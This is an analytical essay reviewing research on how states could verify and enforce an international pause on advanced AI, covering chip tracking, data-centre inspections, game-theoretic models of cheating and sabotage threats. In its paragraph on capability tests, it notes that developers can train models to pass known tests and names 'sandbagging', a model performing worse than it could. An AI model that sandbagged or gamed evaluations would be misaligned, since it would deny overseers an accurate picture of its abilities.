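*d*^*k* is the weight a state gives to the round in which punishment starts. Cooperation holds if that weight is at least half the weight of the present round. Suppose each round is a month, and a government's only reason to discount the future is a 5% chance each month that somebody wins outright. Then *d* is 0.95, and cooperation holds if punishment is delayed by up to 13 months. If the monthly chance is 10%, the longest delay is 6 months. So if inspectors took a year to find a secret project, cooperation would hold in the first case but not in the second.

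### What inspectors could check

Ideally, a treaty would ban dangerous AI directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. It proposes checking instead that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs, in which developers build new models. Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to control because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects.

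Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest study of what states could verify, the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately make worst-case assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

| What states agree to do | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
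|---|---|---|
| **Pool resources in a joint project** | Yes | Yes |
| **Share chips or knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate computing in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row matters most for a pause. The main obstacle is that a country can't prove what its computers are doing without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

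1. Hardware in the data centre turns all the data it handles into short codes. Nobody can work out the data from a code, but changing the data would change the code.
2. The inspected country later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then run the other country's tests, which can also stay secret.
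4. Only the result leaves the building.

Some of the latest AI chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Adding new features to chips would take years, and neither country could fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The alternative is to put separate devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install them within months, and could make them in older factories that both countries can watch.

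Verification technology is still at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot, on a single rack of Nvidia chips, that reruns parts of a computation to check whether the results match what the operator declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its checks and publish the failures. Amodo makes verification hardware and would benefit from more government demand for it, but its account of the pilots is modest.

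Tests of a model's capabilities are less reliable than checks on hardware. A developer who has seen a test can train a model to pass it, which is why Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep part of their tests secret. They also list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could, as an open-ended challenge. An inspector could confirm that a data centre is running the model that passed a test and still not know whether that model is safe.

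*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would then keep confirming that the chips stayed off. This would be very expensive, since the same chips run ordinary AI services, but a state could always prove restraint at the sites it declares.

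### What inspectors could miss

Sites that a state does not declare are harder to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden facilities. They expect the first two tasks to stay manageable. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies supply each stage of production. TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

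Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the site gets smaller. The usual measure is the H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer would see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Good, if nobody is hiding it |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

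The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a state trying to hide a site could also conceal a larger one than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret facility of 100,000 chips, though they think it would be difficult to conceal.

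Records of sales and ownership help in checking an agreement, but they have gaps. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but the number is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster.

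A small hidden site could still break a strict treaty. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is typical in training, a site with 1,000 of them would reach that limit in about a month. The same site would need about 79 years to reach the looser limit of 10²⁷ used in two other proposals. The limits that are easiest to verify therefore restrain developers least. Improvements in algorithms will also keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

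Those improvements come from research, which is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

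Most of the 28 methods in Scher's catalogue therefore deal with people and organisations. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators have at nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI systems could screen research code for forbidden work. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. A US programme for reporting financial fraud has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. That is few enough to watch, though doing so would considerably reduce their privacy. This approach will work less well once AI systems do most of the research, because they are easy to copy and governments could not appeal to their conscience or offer to protect their families.

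### Why a pause gets harder to police

Even good inspections may not stay adequate for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both pause their most advanced AI while their computing power keeps growing. The follower is six months behind. If it cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader already knows. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so at first it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

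The leader has until the follower catches up to discover the cheating and respond. That time shrinks as the pause goes on, because computing power doubles every six months and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that starts cheating after one year of the pause could catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years could do so in 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

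Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, before paying for inspections, and 1 if both race. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if the other does and starts racing again. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery within the window reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%.

Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *mw* to be about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months long. It becomes shorter than that in month 18.9.

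| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

By month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but the inspections would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of the planned three-year pause. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the countries took two months to respond after discovering cheating, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, the agreement would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5.

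The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence for their values. Gan also assumes that being overtaken for a while is a disaster for the leader, though in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full three years while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The general conclusion is more reliable than the dates. As long as computing power keeps growing, a visible lead becomes a poorer guide to how much time the leader has to respond.

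Deterrence is also a low standard. A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose about 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 it gains. A government that feared losing everything might reject inspections that would, in theory, be enough to deter cheating.

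The result also depends on how close the rivals are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and the same six-month lag, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and no agreement would be possible unless monitoring became cheaper. The large American advantage in computing power would therefore make a pause easier to police, although in Roussel and colleagues' model a large lead gives the country behind more reason to race.

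Growth in computing power makes an agreement harder to enforce over time, but a cap on chip production could slow or even stop that growth. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a cap. Governments would then have to agree on how many chips each country may have, and the United States and China have opposite interests on that question.

### When knowing more about a rival helps

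All of this assumes that openness makes restraint easier, but models disagree on whether it does. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the opposite, that hidden capabilities make it harder for two developers to keep to the pace of safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer releases it. A developer that speeds up can build a lead during that time, and keeps the lead even after its rival notices and starts racing. If the danger from racing is low, neither developer will hold back, however short the delay. If the danger is high enough, both hold back, however long the delay. At levels of danger in between, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough.

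That limit can vary a lot with the annual risk of disaster. With the numbers used earlier for this model, the middle range is a risk between 10% and 20%. If the developers also discount future profits by 30% a year, restraint survives a delay of about three years when the risk is 15%, but only about six months when it is 11%.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what the players learn and what they can do about it.

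| | Armstrong and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | How much safety to give up, chosen once | How fast to go, chosen at every moment |
| **What players learn** | How capable the rival is before they choose | Whether the rival has sped up |
| **What they can do about it** | Take more risk if the race is close | Answer by racing |

In the first model, learning that a rival is close can only encourage a team to cut corners, because there is no later round in which restraint could be rewarded. In the second, the risk of being caught deters both sides from cheating. Governments would therefore do best to learn whether a rival is keeping an agreement without learning exactly how capable it is. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could do roughly that, since it would report only whether a computation broke the rules.

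Faster detection can still hinder cooperation. In another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each developer can stop permanently but doesn't know whether its rival ever would. Each would prefer to stop only after seeing the other stop. Better monitoring reduces the harm from waiting, so when trust is moderate, it can at first discourage both from stopping. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again. A treaty requiring both countries to stop on the same day would reduce this problem, because neither could wait for the other to go first.

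### Detection is not enforcement

The best precedent for inspections between hostile powers is nuclear arms control. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of missile and let each other's inspectors watch. But in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and after years of complaints had no effect, the United States withdrew in 2019.

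An AI agreement would be harder to check and enforce than one on missiles. Inspectors who had counted a country's missiles knew fairly well what it could do with them, and destroying a missile permanently removed it. Counting the chips in a building does not show what they are computing, and a country can restart a paused AI programme in a day with more computing power than it had before. The United States could also spend five years arguing with Russia because the forbidden missiles were unlikely to decide the whole contest, whereas in Gan's example the response has to come within months.

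#### Threats of sabotage

In Gan's analysis, a state responds to a broken agreement by racing again. This threat is credible only if racing is better than letting the rival win, so it is empty if a race would very probably end in catastrophe. When Gan replaces the chosen payoffs with the scenario's own 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It can't hold earlier because safety research hasn't yet made a race less deadly enough for the threat to be credible.

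Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage, then through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build it. The proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, needs no treaty and little trust.

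Its main weakness is the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may help companies repair flaws in their software and catch saboteurs, which would leave missiles as the only threat that still worked. A state might then fire on a nuclear-armed rival's data centre because it was mistaken about what was inside.

Such mistakes could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it did and 10% of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is

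(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

An alarm like that would justify sending inspectors but not launching missiles. Any threat of sabotage would be much safer alongside an agreement that let inspectors look first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, Scher notes, lets members demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though none has ever done so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the threat to become less effective, since better algorithms and hardware will eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They still think it deserves study, because a race carries its own risk of war and they can't tell which risk is greater.

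#### Clubs of states

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest agreements that make breaking the rules worse for a party than keeping them, so that careful developers have the advantage. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus worked out a similar arrangement for climate policy, in which a club of countries would all put a price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. He calculated that even fairly low tariffs could keep a large club stable, because countries outside it would lose more in trade than they saved by polluting.

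An AI club could give its members chips, models and a share of the profits, and withhold them from outsiders. In the payoffs used earlier, a state gains 2 by cheating on a partner that holds back, so a penalty of more than 2 for each round of cheating removes the incentive to cheat. If the club catches a cheater in only a quarter of those rounds, the penalty each time has to exceed 8. Weak inspections therefore make a club harder to sustain, as they do a treaty.

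Such a club might work well for influencing countries that can't build the most advanced AI without foreign chips. Many members of Pax Silica already want secure access to American models. A club could stop companies from moving forbidden projects to those countries. The main objection is that it would have little leverage over the United States and China, whose membership matters most. Each can retaliate against a tariff, and American chip controls have so far encouraged China to make its own chips.

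The climate comparison fails for enforcement too. A country that refuses to cut emissions saves some money but gains no power over the others, and the harm builds up over decades, which leaves time for tariffs to work. A state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage within a year would not care much about tariffs the year after.

Promises to share benefits have a similar flaw, because the loser of a race would have to trust the winner to share its gains when nobody could make it do so. Handing over benefits earlier is more credible, but Harack and colleagues warn that the receiving state cannot easily prove that it won't use them against the giver. A joint project avoids some of these difficulties because each member can see what the others are doing, and it is the only kind of agreement in the Oxford table that states could fully verify today. Harack and colleagues mention the European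 Coal and Steel Community, which bound France and West Germany together in the 1950s. A joint project would require the United States and China to accept a much closer partnership than either has proposed.

### Two proposals to governments

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines many of these ideas in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only at audited sites and make their research transparent. Fudenberg and Koh add that the plan also relies on the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres.

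The pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example could hold. The plan would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or larger gains from cooperation. The plan does allow time to prepare. If Harack and colleagues were right in 2025 that five years of serious work could make data-centre rules verifiable, the tools could be ready well before 2035, provided somebody funds the work soon.

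Employees of the leading AI companies asked for roughly this on 28 July 2026. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,386 signatures by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The employees mainly asked for the means to slow down, which a government could provide without promising to use them.

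Governments' willingness to pay for better inspections could help distinguish the three explanations. A government that wants restraint but distrusts its rival should be eager to pay, since better inspections would remove the main obstacle. A government that believes it is trapped in a race should want them too, if they could work fast enough. One that expects to win, or that objects to any rules its rival would accept, has much less reason to pay for them.
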